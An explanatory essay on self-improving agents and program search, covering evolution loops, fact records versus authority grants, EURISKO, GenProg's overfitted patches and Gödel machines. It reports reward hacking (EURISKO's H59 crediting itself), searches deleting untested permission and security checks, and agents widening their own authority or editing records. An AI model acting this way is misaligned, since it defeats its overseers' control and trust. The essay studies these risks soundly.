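# Self-improving software and program search: what carries over from one version to the next

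## What do these systems change, and what are facts and authority?

Program search looks for better software by generating variants of a program, testing them and building on the ones that do well. In recent systems, a large language model usually writes the variants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes language models proposing mutations (edits to an existing program), with the results of running the code guiding the search.

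Some of these systems are agents that revise themselves. An agent is a language model together with the code that lets it act through tools. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. After a hundred revisions, an agent may have little in common with the version its developers first examined, but it may well still have the same passwords, budget and access to other people's files.

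### One turn of the loop

Nearly all of these systems repeat the same cycle. They choose an earlier version as a parent, propose a change to it, run the changed version, score it, and keep or discard it. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for a coding agent, which edits its own code, runs a test suite and keeps whichever version passes more tests.

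A small coding agent, invented here for illustration, consists of a language model and a few hundred lines of Python that give the model a bug report, let it read and edit files, and stop it after ten minutes. Its developers have collected fifty old bugs, with tests for each. This collection is the evaluator, the tests or scoring program used to measure how good a variant is. The agent fixes twenty of the fifty bugs. The developers put this version and its score into an archive, the stored set of earlier versions from which later ones descend. Because the archive has only one entry, that version will be the parent of the next one.

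The improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, reads the logs of the thirty failures. In many of them, the agent ran the tests and got back a long error report but passed only the first few lines to the model, while the useful message was at the bottom. The improver suggests passing on the last lines instead. This is a proposal, a change that has not yet been applied. The system copies the agent, applies the edit to the copy, and tries it on two or three bugs to check that it runs at all. It then tests the copy on all fifty bugs, and the copy fixes twenty-six. The system adds the copy to the archive with its score and a pointer to its parent, so the next turn starts with two versions to choose from. A version's lineage is the series of versions found by following these pointers back to the original.

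*Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better ways for agents to store and retrieve what they have learned. The proposer submits each candidate design with a written hypothesis about what the change should do and why it should help, and it can repair crashes within a fixed limit. The system then measures the candidate's accuracy and running cost on a fixed set of tasks. It archives every candidate it measures, including those that others clearly beat, so that a later proposal can return to an abandoned line of work. The system withholds a second set of tasks until the search is over.

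Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of self-improving agents, write the cycle with three functions. P generates a candidate from the current system, F attaches feedback to it, and R decides what the next round starts from. With Aₜ for the system at round t:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

In this formula, R determines what is kept, so it can discard even an excellent candidate from P. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which an agent keeps failing to search for papers by date. It inspects its logs, finds that they leave out the details of each request, and edits its logging code to include them. The search still fails, but the new logs show that the agent has been sending dates in a format the search tool rejects, and the agent fixes this in the next round. Some systems keep a candidate only if it scores higher than the current one. They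 would discard the logging edit because it didn't raise the score, and so lose the evidence that led to the real repair.

In this literature, "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include this dependence on an evaluator in their definition of self-improvement and trace the failures they survey back to it. The loop itself therefore doesn't favor versions that preserve what the evaluator does not test.

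### Four things that can change

A good deal of confusion about self-improving AI comes from running together systems that revise quite different things.

In the simplest case, the system changes a program separate from itself. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent edits a file called program.py, can run experiments on it, and commits it for formal evaluation. The framework scores and archives each committed version. The agent accumulates some experience because it keeps one long conversation throughout the search, but the search changes program.py, not the agent's own code.

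The invented example above revises the agent's harness, which is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, workflow and control code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the scaffold and writes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and Σ is the scaffold. In the example, θ stayed the same and one line of Σ changed, which was enough for the agent to handle six more bugs.

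The example left open who wrote that line. If a separate program with fixed instructions wrote it, the agent got better at fixing bugs, but the improver's ability to propose edits did not change. If the agent wrote it, any change to the agent may also change the improver. Some systems are designed to let the improver change. Hyperagents, a system covered in Zhou and colleagues' survey, has one agent that does the tasks and another that proposes improvements, and the code of both can be revised.

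Finally, a system can change the model's weights. SEAL, also in that survey, has a model write its own training material, trains the model on it, and rewards the model for material that improved its performance.

Most of the systems relevant here do not change the model's weights. Of the 102 methods catalogued at the end of Zhou and colleagues' survey, 16 change model parameters, and six of those also revise something outside the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because changes to a scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to undo than retraining, which also takes far more computation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that storing a skill or revising a harness leaves the weights as they were, so a higher score afterwards does not show that the model has learned anything. An agent can still change while its model stays the same. For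 example, adding a tool that sends email lets the agent do things its previous version could not.

### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

A system can improve itself repeatedly without getting better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea that a gain makes later gains easier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

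Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines recursive self-improvement in terms one could in principle measure. A system achieves "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next comparable improvement, or gets a bigger one from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. Suppose the coding agent needed a hundred proposals to raise its score by six bugs fixed. There is recursive gain if its successor makes the next comparable improvement in sixty, but not if it needs a hundred again, however high the score is by then. It is hard to judge which improvements are comparable, because the bugs still unfixed after ten rounds tend to be the hard ones, and an improver that has got better may look as if it hasn't.

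*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser test, under which a retained change need only alter how the next improvement comes about. An agent that rewrites its own editing code passes even if the rewrite makes it a worse editor. Much of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement already exists seems to come from writers using these two different tests. The evidence that systems pass the stricter test is thin. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that nothing yet establishes reliably accelerating improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, lists a two-round test of recursion as an open problem.

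A research organisation of people, AI agents and automated tests can also improve recursively, even if no single program rewrites itself, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model this wider kind of feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Their back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

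Recursion matters fairly little to what carries over between versions, though, because an improver that never changes can still remove a safety check from a lineage during ordinary revision.

### Facts and authority

Suppose someone lets an assistant program buy office supplies from one shop, up to £200 this month. On the 3rd, the assistant buys £60 of paper.

It is a fact that £60 left the account on the 3rd, and there is a receipt for it. The assistant's permission to spend £200 holds because a person with the right to spend the money gave it, not because of anything that happened in the shop or the bank. Authority here means the effects that the surrounding system will permit an agent to cause on someone's behalf, and a grant is the act of giving it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant name the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on value,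 an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. The supplies example settles the first four, but nobody has said whether the assistant may hand the job to another program or whether anyone must approve a purchase first, and either omission could cause problems.

A fact record is a store of what happened or was established, with its source, that the changing part of the system cannot rewrite. This restriction matters because the assistant's remaining budget of £140 depends on both the grant and the record. If the assistant could delete the £60 purchase from the record, it would again have £200 to spend without any change to the grant.

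The source of a claim matters just as much. If a colleague emails that the boss "would probably be fine with £500", an assistant that condenses its mail into notes for later use can safely write "colleague thinks £500 might be acceptable". Writing "budget: £500" would turn a guess into a rule. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) is a benchmark for this error. It marks a stored memory as "upgraded" when the memory drops the limiting source and presents a report or a suggestion as a fact about the user, a decision or a standing rule. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a related error in how agents treat their tools. Some tools observe the world, such as a query to the bank, while others only generate statements, such as a summariser. Passing a claim through a tool that only generates statements adds no support for it. The paper makes a conceptual argument about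 design and does not measure how often agents go wrong.

*From Evidence to Effect* (2026) shows that a history of events cannot replace a record of permissions. The researchers gave models tasks with evidence from Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and the models got 0 of 32 right. They also got 0 of 32 with access to the candidate versions themselves. With receipts that supplied the facts about authority, they got all 32. The zeros were expected, because the researchers had built the tasks so that the evidence alone was ambiguous. But real histories are often ambiguous in this way, since a log showing that a change went in does not establish whether anyone had agreed to it.

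### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate three things that can change as an agent evolves. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is which actions its harness lets it express. Authority is what effects the surrounding system will permit. The office assistant may have the competence to work out that a £450 bulk order is the better bargain. Its payment tool may accept any amount, which gives it the affordance to place the order. But its authority stops at £200, and a properly built payment system will reject the order. If nothing outside the agent checks the amount, the £200 limit is only an instruction, and in practice the agent can spend whatever the tool accepts.

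Becoming much better at its job does not by itself entitle an agent to a larger budget. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot fit to work alone in a warehouse does not therefore have permission to work alone in a care home, though its abilities are the same in both places. *ARC* adds that a more capable system, left to itself for longer, can do more harm before anyone steps in, so the evidence required should increase with the level of independence.

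Zhang and Zhang object that a good record suggests only that an agent will use its authority effectively. It does not establish that the agent will resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page, that a newly added tool has no wider effects than the old one, or that a descendant deserves the trust its parent had. The agent has also often produced the test results and logs that make up the record, so it has some control over the evidence for giving it more authority. An agent's need for more authority is not enough to justify granting it either. In *AgentBetta* (2026), a system that adjusts an agent's tools and permissions to the task, the controller can predict that an extra operation would help, but it can select only from operations that someone outside has already made eligible.

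Zhang and Zhang accept the objection that an agent whose permissions never grow will eventually be unable to finish useful work, or will ask for approval so often that the user clicks yes without reading. They would let an agent gain authority by performing well, but only up to a ceiling that the user set in advance and that performance cannot change. That seems right as far as it goes, though a person still has to grant the authority, even when the agent's competence is an excellent reason to do so.

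In their example, a user authorises a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent later saves some untrusted tool output as a rule for future use, replaces its local test routine with one that calls a service over the network, and hands the next stage of the work to a second agent that publishes releases. If the original permission is still in force, all of this may run with access to the code, the network and the user's credentials, even though the user evaluated only the initial version.

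Program search can put hundreds of such changes between the agent someone approved and the agent now running. Some properties of the original survive because the evaluator tests for them. Others survive because they sit behind a fixed boundary, a part of the system that holds the fact record and the grants and that the improver cannot edit. Still others survive by luck, because no edit has touched them yet, and these are hard to identify from the outside. After many rounds, which properties of the first version still hold, and why?

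## How were programs searched for before language models?

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called AM to look for new mathematical concepts. AM stored the definition of each concept as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language, and made new concepts by editing old ones. For instance, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them.

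Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided which edits AM tried and which results it pursued. AM could not add to these rules or change them. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to add rules, since the old ones were little help in the new fields it had opened up. He therefore built a successor, EURISKO, that could also revise its heuristics, and so change much of its own improver.

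### EURISKO

At first Lenat applied the heuristics to one another, and the results were nearly always useless. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were more than a page of code. A blind edit to a page of code usually breaks it. Over about six years he and his colleagues cut the rules into smaller pieces called slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether a rule could apply, and another might hold the instructions for defining new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits to pieces of that size often produced rules that made sense.

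EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so a rule that could edit a concept could also edit a rule. Each entry had a Worth between 0 and 1000. The entry for the energy gun, a weapon in a space war game, started with a Worth of 500. In simulated battles, a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Ships that relied on the guns lost, and the entry's Worth fell to 100. Heuristics gained and lost Worth too, and the most general ones had low scores because they seldom produced anything useful.

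One of EURISKO's heuristics, H12, had succeeded many times, and another rule was to generalise anything with such a record. H12's quick test required several conditions to hold at once, so EURISKO changed the AND between them to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The rule about AND and OR became permanent. If it later saved effort, this was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, but Lenat does not measure the effort saved.

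Another early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what made it so good. They eventually found that whenever EURISKO produced a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59's score depended on that list, and H59 could write to it. Researchers now call this reward hacking. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could have edited an ordinary safeguard too. The team therefore put a small amount of code at a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. This was an early fixed boundary, although Lenat does not say exactly what it covered.

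At one point EURISKO also acquired a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that rule was among the first it deleted, so the other machine-written heuristics survived.

EURISKO's best-known successes came from the war game *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players design a fleet within a budget, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat started the program with a fleet of twenty large ships, similar to most human entrants' fleets. It settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with large numbers of small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. Much of the design exploited quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the nearest power of ten below, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that the first hit left enough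 crew to keep the ship fully working.

Lenat wanted ships that would win, and these won under the rules as written, whereas H59 had interfered with the scoring. He says that little of what EURISKO found would apply to real naval design.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which removed most of the winning fleet's advantages. Many of EURISKO's designs and specific design rules were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked, including one that recommended solutions that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. EURISKO produced a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again. In this one case, the knowledge that remained useful after the evaluator changed was the knowledge least specific to the old rules.

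About every twelve hours of running time, Lenat went through the results himself, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. This makes it hard to tell which heuristics EURISKO would have kept based on its scores alone. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. In set theory and number theory, EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to the field, and its attempts to change its own control code always introduced bugs.

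### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza did much to develop and popularise from the late 1980s, keeps a population of programs, scores each with a fitness function, and builds the next generation mainly from the better ones. Most of the edits are random, so the method relies less on rules about which edits are promising.

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. In x × (x + 1), the multiplication sign is at the top, with x on one branch and the sum x + 1 on the other. The search can replace one branch with another, and the result will still be a well-formed expression.

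For example, the goal might be to find a formula that turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 2, 6 and 12. The fitness function adds up how far a formula's four answers are from these targets, so a perfect formula has a total error of 0. One member of the population, x × 2, gives 0, 2, 4 and 6, for a total error of 8. Another, (x + 1) − 3, gives −2, −1, 0 and 1, for a total error of 22.

Crossover picks a branch in each parent and swaps them. Suppose it picks the 2 in the first parent and the branch (x + 1) in the second. The children are x × (x + 1) and 2 − 3. The first gives exactly 0, 2, 6 and 12. The second is always −1, with a total error of 24. That is worse than either parent, so selection will probably discard it. Mutation needs only one parent. It might replace the 2 in x × 2 with a 5, or with a new random branch.

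The perfect score covers only four inputs, though. The formula x(x + 1) + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also has an error of 0, because its second term is zero for all four. For an input of 4, x(x + 1) gives 20 and the longer formula gives 44, and the fitness function doesn't determine which is right. A program has overfitted if it does well on the cases used to score it but badly on others.

### GenProg

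Koza's method builds programs from scratch, but the same kind of search can start from software that people already use. Researchers call this genetic improvement. The aim may be to make a program faster or, in automatic repair, to remove a particular bug. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described a repair system, later named GenProg, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. They knew of no earlier use of genetic programming on off-the-shelf software.

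GenProg's worked example is a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then runs forever. The user supplies this case as a failing test, along with tests the program already passes, such as one where 1071 and 1029 should give 21. The passing tests help keep GenProg from breaking what already works. Without them, it could accept a program that printed its second number and stopped, which is correct for 0 and 55 but gives 1029 instead of 21 for 1071 and 1029.

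GenProg first decides where to edit by running the tests and recording which statements each one executes. A statement gets a weight of 1 if it runs only in the failing test, and a much smaller weight, such as 0.01, if it also runs in a passing test. GenProg does not directly edit statements that the failing test never reaches. In the example, the lines that handle a first number of zero get a weight of 1.

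It then makes a population of altered copies. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts another after it. Any new statement comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another. Crossover mixes an altered copy with the original program, so each child has only some of the copy's edits.

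GenProg compiles each variant, runs the tests, and scores it by a weighted sum of the tests it passes. It discards any variant that does not compile or that passes no tests, and higher-scoring variants are more likely to become parents. The search stops when a variant passes every test. In the example, the successful variant adds a statement that ends the program after it prints 55 and a pointless subtraction. A final step removes any edit that isn't needed to pass the tests, which leaves only the statement that ends the program.

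Weimer and colleagues reported repairing ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, a set of slides by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, also covers an infinite loop in Microsoft's Zune music player that occurred on the last day of a leap year. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, at about $8 each. Papers on two related systems reported that RSRepair, which searched at random, fixed all 24 of the bugs it was tried on, a subset of GenProg's 55, and that AE fixed 54 of the 105.

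### Plausible patches and correct ones

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found no systematic check of whether these patches were right. They downloaded the patches, reran the tests, and examined those that passed. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test, and correct if it actually repairs the defect.

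| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Only the first five RSRepair patches for each bug were examined. Of the 105 "bugs", 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to what the software did, so there was nothing to repair.

Faults in the testing explain the gap between reported and plausible fixes. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error. GenProg could therefore accept a patch that produced the wrong image, and 137 of its 155 libtiff patches failed when Qi and colleagues compared the output with the correct output. The developers of PHP, a programming language, had written their test script in PHP. GenProg ran this script on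 the version of PHP it had just edited, so a bad edit could make the script report success when a test had failed. GenProg's own test code could also mistake a crash for a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches actually passed. As with H59, the code being evaluated could affect its own evaluation, although here a random edit was enough.

Of the 414 patches GenProg had produced, 110 were plausible, meaning they still passed the tests once the testing was corrected, but only 5 were correct. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Typically the bug was in a feature that only the failing test used, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others.

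One libtiff bug was in a check for integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can sometimes exploit. The check rejected input it should have accepted, and one of the tests showed this. No test supplied input that the check ought to reject, so a variant could remove the check without failing any test. The patches removed it, which brought back a vulnerability from an earlier version that had let a remote attacker run code of their choice.

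A permission check can disappear in the same way. Suppose a file server confirms that a user may delete a file before deleting it, but every test logs in as an administrator. A variant without the check passes every test, and may score higher if speed counts. For selection to favour versions with the check, the developers need a test in which the server must refuse an unauthorised user. Tests preserve only the behaviour they exercise, so an edit can remove anything else, including the program's purpose and its limits on who may do what.

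Some deletions were useful. One patch let a web server start when it met an unknown configuration setting, and others avoided memory errors by never freeing the memory, which human programmers sometimes do too. A deletion can also show a developer where the fault is. But Qi and colleagues doubted that the evolutionary search was contributing much. They built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or returning early from a function. For each bug where Kali found a plausible patch, it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems.

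### Beyond the test suite

Qi and colleagues found that better tests, the obvious remedy for overfitting, did not lead GenProg to correct patches. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had wrongly patched. It generated 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it generated none.

The better tests ruled out the bad patches, but GenProg did not find good ones to replace them. One likely reason is that it could seldom have built a correct patch from the statements already in the program. The search space of SPR, a later system with a wider range of edits, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. The scores also gave the search little guidance. Most bugs came with a single failing test, so the original program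 already passed every test but one, and a partly repaired variant scored no better than the original.

SPR's first plausible patch was correct for 12 of the bugs. Prophet, which ranks candidates by how much they resemble successful human fixes, found correct patches for 14. Fan Long and Martin Rinard built both systems and also worked on the re-examination, so they had an interest in the comparison. Prophet uses information that the tests lack, but a patch that looks like a good human fix can still remove a check that no test covers.

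A separate 2015 study by Durieux and colleagues gave similar results for Java. They ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs and examined 42 plausible patches by hand. Only 8 were undoubtedly correct. Qi and colleagues accept that deletion would succeed less often with tests that covered more of the faulty features, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other software. The developers of GenProg's benchmark were working on the testing faults. By the time the re-examination went to press, they had fixed the problem with crashes, but the edited version of PHP still ran its own tests. Langdon's bibliography records that the 2009 paper was named most influential paper at a leading software engineering conference in 2019, and links to a retrospective talk entitled "It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean".

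Some repair systems use information about how a program normally runs. ClearView records conditions that hold throughout normal use. When an attack violates one of them, ClearView patches the running program to respond to the violation. In a trial on the Firefox browser, an opposing team tried to exploit ten vulnerabilities. ClearView's patches blocked nine of them, and at least four of those patches were correct. The patched browser also correctly displayed 57 harmless pages that the team had chosen and ClearView had not encountered. These pages provide better evidence than another run of the original tests, because a patch that had removed a feature might well have failed on one of them.

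However, conditions learned in this way describe what has usually happened, and that pattern may be accidental. If only administrators happened to delete files on the server during the recording, "the user is an administrator" would look just like a real restriction on who may delete files. AutoFix-E, another repair system, uses conditions that programmers have written into the code as requirements, so it can preserve those requirements even if they have never come up in use.

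## What would a system that proves its own rewrites preserve?

A test checks a program on one input, whereas a proof can cover every input the program will ever receive. *Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design, and no one appears to have built a full one. It is still useful here because it separates an evaluator that makes mistakes from one that correctly measures the wrong thing, two problems that are easy to confuse in real systems.

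### The program and its proof searcher

The machine's software, p, has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning program, such as a robot controller. The other searches for proofs. Both parts belong to p, so a rewrite can replace either.

The machine runs for a lifetime of T steps and receives a reward r(t) at each step. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

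u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's whole internal state, including its code, and Env is the state of its surroundings. The designer can choose a different utility function, such as one based on the worst case, as long as it can be stated formally.

The proof searcher starts from six kinds of axiom. The examples in the table are for an office assistant that buys supplies.

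| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the stored data | This instruction adds 1 to a counter |
| Reward | What earns reward, and what actions cost | A delivered order earns 3 |
| Environment | How the surroundings respond to the machine | The shop delivers 99% of orders within a week |
| Uncertainty | The rules of probability, arithmetic and text handling | The probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1 |
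| Initial state | The software and data at the start | The text of the original code |
| Utility | The overall goal | Expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life |

Software can contain a full description of itself because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, which build a proof one line at a time. A technique can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines. It can also read part of the machine's storage and add what it finds there as a theorem, with the time of the reading. The instructions allow no other kind of line, so an invalid step cannot enter a proof. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called switchprog. The machine runs switchprog only if the proof ends in a "target theorem" of this form:

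u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The theorem compares the expected utility of switching now with that of continuing to search. Both sides of the comparison describe the same machine at the same moment, t₁, except for one bit. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes control, and if it is 0, p keeps running and searching for other rewrites. Only a built-in routine can set the bit, which it does after checking for the theorem. Once switchprog is running, it can overwrite all of p, including that routine, but not the few parts of storage reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

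### In what sense each rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, in a specific sense, a machine can accept the first improvement it finds without missing a much better one. The value of continuing to search already includes the value of any rewrites the machine would find later, so a rewrite that is better than continuing to search is also better than waiting for them.

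Suppose that a rewrite available today would bring an expected reward of 110 and end the search. If the machine waited until tomorrow, it would find a rewrite worth 130, and the delay would cost 5. Searching on is then worth 125. The inequality 110 > 125 is false, so a machine with sound axioms cannot prove it and does not switch. (If today's rewrite left the search running, the machine might be able to collect both gains, and switching would be worth more than 110.)

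"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the searcher the machine started with. The theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, since anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. But consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an assistant whose axioms contain last year's prices could correctly deduce from them that a rewrite will save money, and lose money by adopting it.

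The machine also never adopts a rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also fail to prove many provable ones. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits and cannot do much either where no proof exists. He may be right about proof, but people adopt most software improvements on much weaker evidence, which a Gödel machine cannot do.

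### What a proof of benefit leaves out

Each rewrite preserves, and usually increases, expected benefit under the utility function and axioms in use at the time. Any other property of the old version lasts only if removing it would reduce that benefit, or if the searcher has not yet found a proof that removing it would help.

Suppose a Gödel machine runs the earlier file server, which checks whether a user may delete a file. The machine earns reward for each completed deletion and loses a little reward for computing time. If its utility function attaches no penalty to unauthorised deletions, the check only slows the server down and blocks deletions that would earn reward. The machine can prove that removing the check raises utility, and will then remove it. In program search, a check can vanish because the tests miss it. Here the check vanishes even though the proof covers every user and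 request, because the utility function gives it no value. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed switch rule, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine could drop the check even if doing so left utility unchanged.

The designers could instead write the permission into the utility function by subtracting 1,000 for each unauthorised deletion. The machine would then break the limit whenever it expected to gain more than 1,000 by doing so. A much larger penalty would prevent most of these violations, but the machine would still need a way to tell which deletions are unauthorised. If it could edit the list of permissions, it might avoid the penalty by adding names to it.

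The reward needs the same protection, as EURISKO's self-crediting rule H59 showed. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms grants 3 units of reward whenever two particular bits of storage are both 1, on the assumption that only outside input can change those bits. If the machine could set the bits itself, accurate hardware axioms would let it prove that setting them would earn more reward than doing the work, so requiring a proof would not prevent reward hacking.

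The utility function is also part of the code, so a rewrite may change it. Schmidhuber requires the new function to be provably better according to the old one. This rules out a switch to a bogus function that assigns enormous rewards, because those rewards don't count under the old function. But parts of the old function can still be lost. Suppose the office assistant's utility function contains a £200 spending limit, and its axioms wrongly imply that nothing on sale costs more than £200 in total. The limit then never affects a decision, and checking it takes time, so the assistant can prove that a shorter function without the limit would do better. When the shop later offers a £450 bulk order, the assistant no longer has a spending limit to apply.

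The machine can also remove the requirement of proof. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, so the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. He expects that in most environments it would keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

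Schmidhuber argues that a single proof also covers later rewrites, because utility counts all future reward, including the results of changes that later versions make. But to find such a proof, the machine may have to show that a new version, which will itself rely on proofs, will make good decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most straightforward way to show this fails. They study agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

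In a simple case, a parent agent acts only if a proof system T proves that the action is safe. The parent is considering building a successor that uses the same rule and the same system. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

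The parent can establish step 1 by examining the successor's code. It has to prove step 2 within T, even though step 2 seems obvious to anyone who trusts T. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits what it can prove. For any statement φ, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ", then T can prove φ itself. So T can prove step 2 for an action only if it can prove directly that the action is safe. If T could prove step 2 for all actions, it could prove every action safe, including harmful ones such as emptying the company's bank account.

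The parent could do without step 2 if it could list the successor's actions in advance and prove each one safe. Usually it can't, particularly if the successor is more capable. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) examines how a system can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than the current one. The entry of the same name in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not work out its exact moves in advance, but they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and searching effectively. Likewise, the parent has to reason about whatever the successor may do, so it needs a general statement like step 2.

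A parent can partly avoid this obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor's, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each later successor must then use a still weaker system, so if ten such systems are available, the chain ends after ten versions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle in certain formal settings, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

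A parent can also avoid the obstacle by requiring only high confidence in its successor, because it then does not have to prove step 2. People trust their own future reasoning on much the same basis. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The standard Gödel machine cannot avoid the obstacle this way because, although it calculates with probabilities, it has to prove its conclusions about them in an ordinary formal system.

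The successor could also submit a proof for each proposed action to a checker that neither agent can change. The agents then do not need to prove that T is reliable, because the people who installed the checker have already decided to rely on it. However, no later version can replace the checker with a better one.

Löb's theorem does not imply that the successor will do anything unsafe. T may be entirely reliable, and an outside observer may have good reason to think so. The more likely result is that a Gödel machine would pass up useful rewrites to its own proof searcher because it could not justify them.

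### Why no one has built a full Gödel machine

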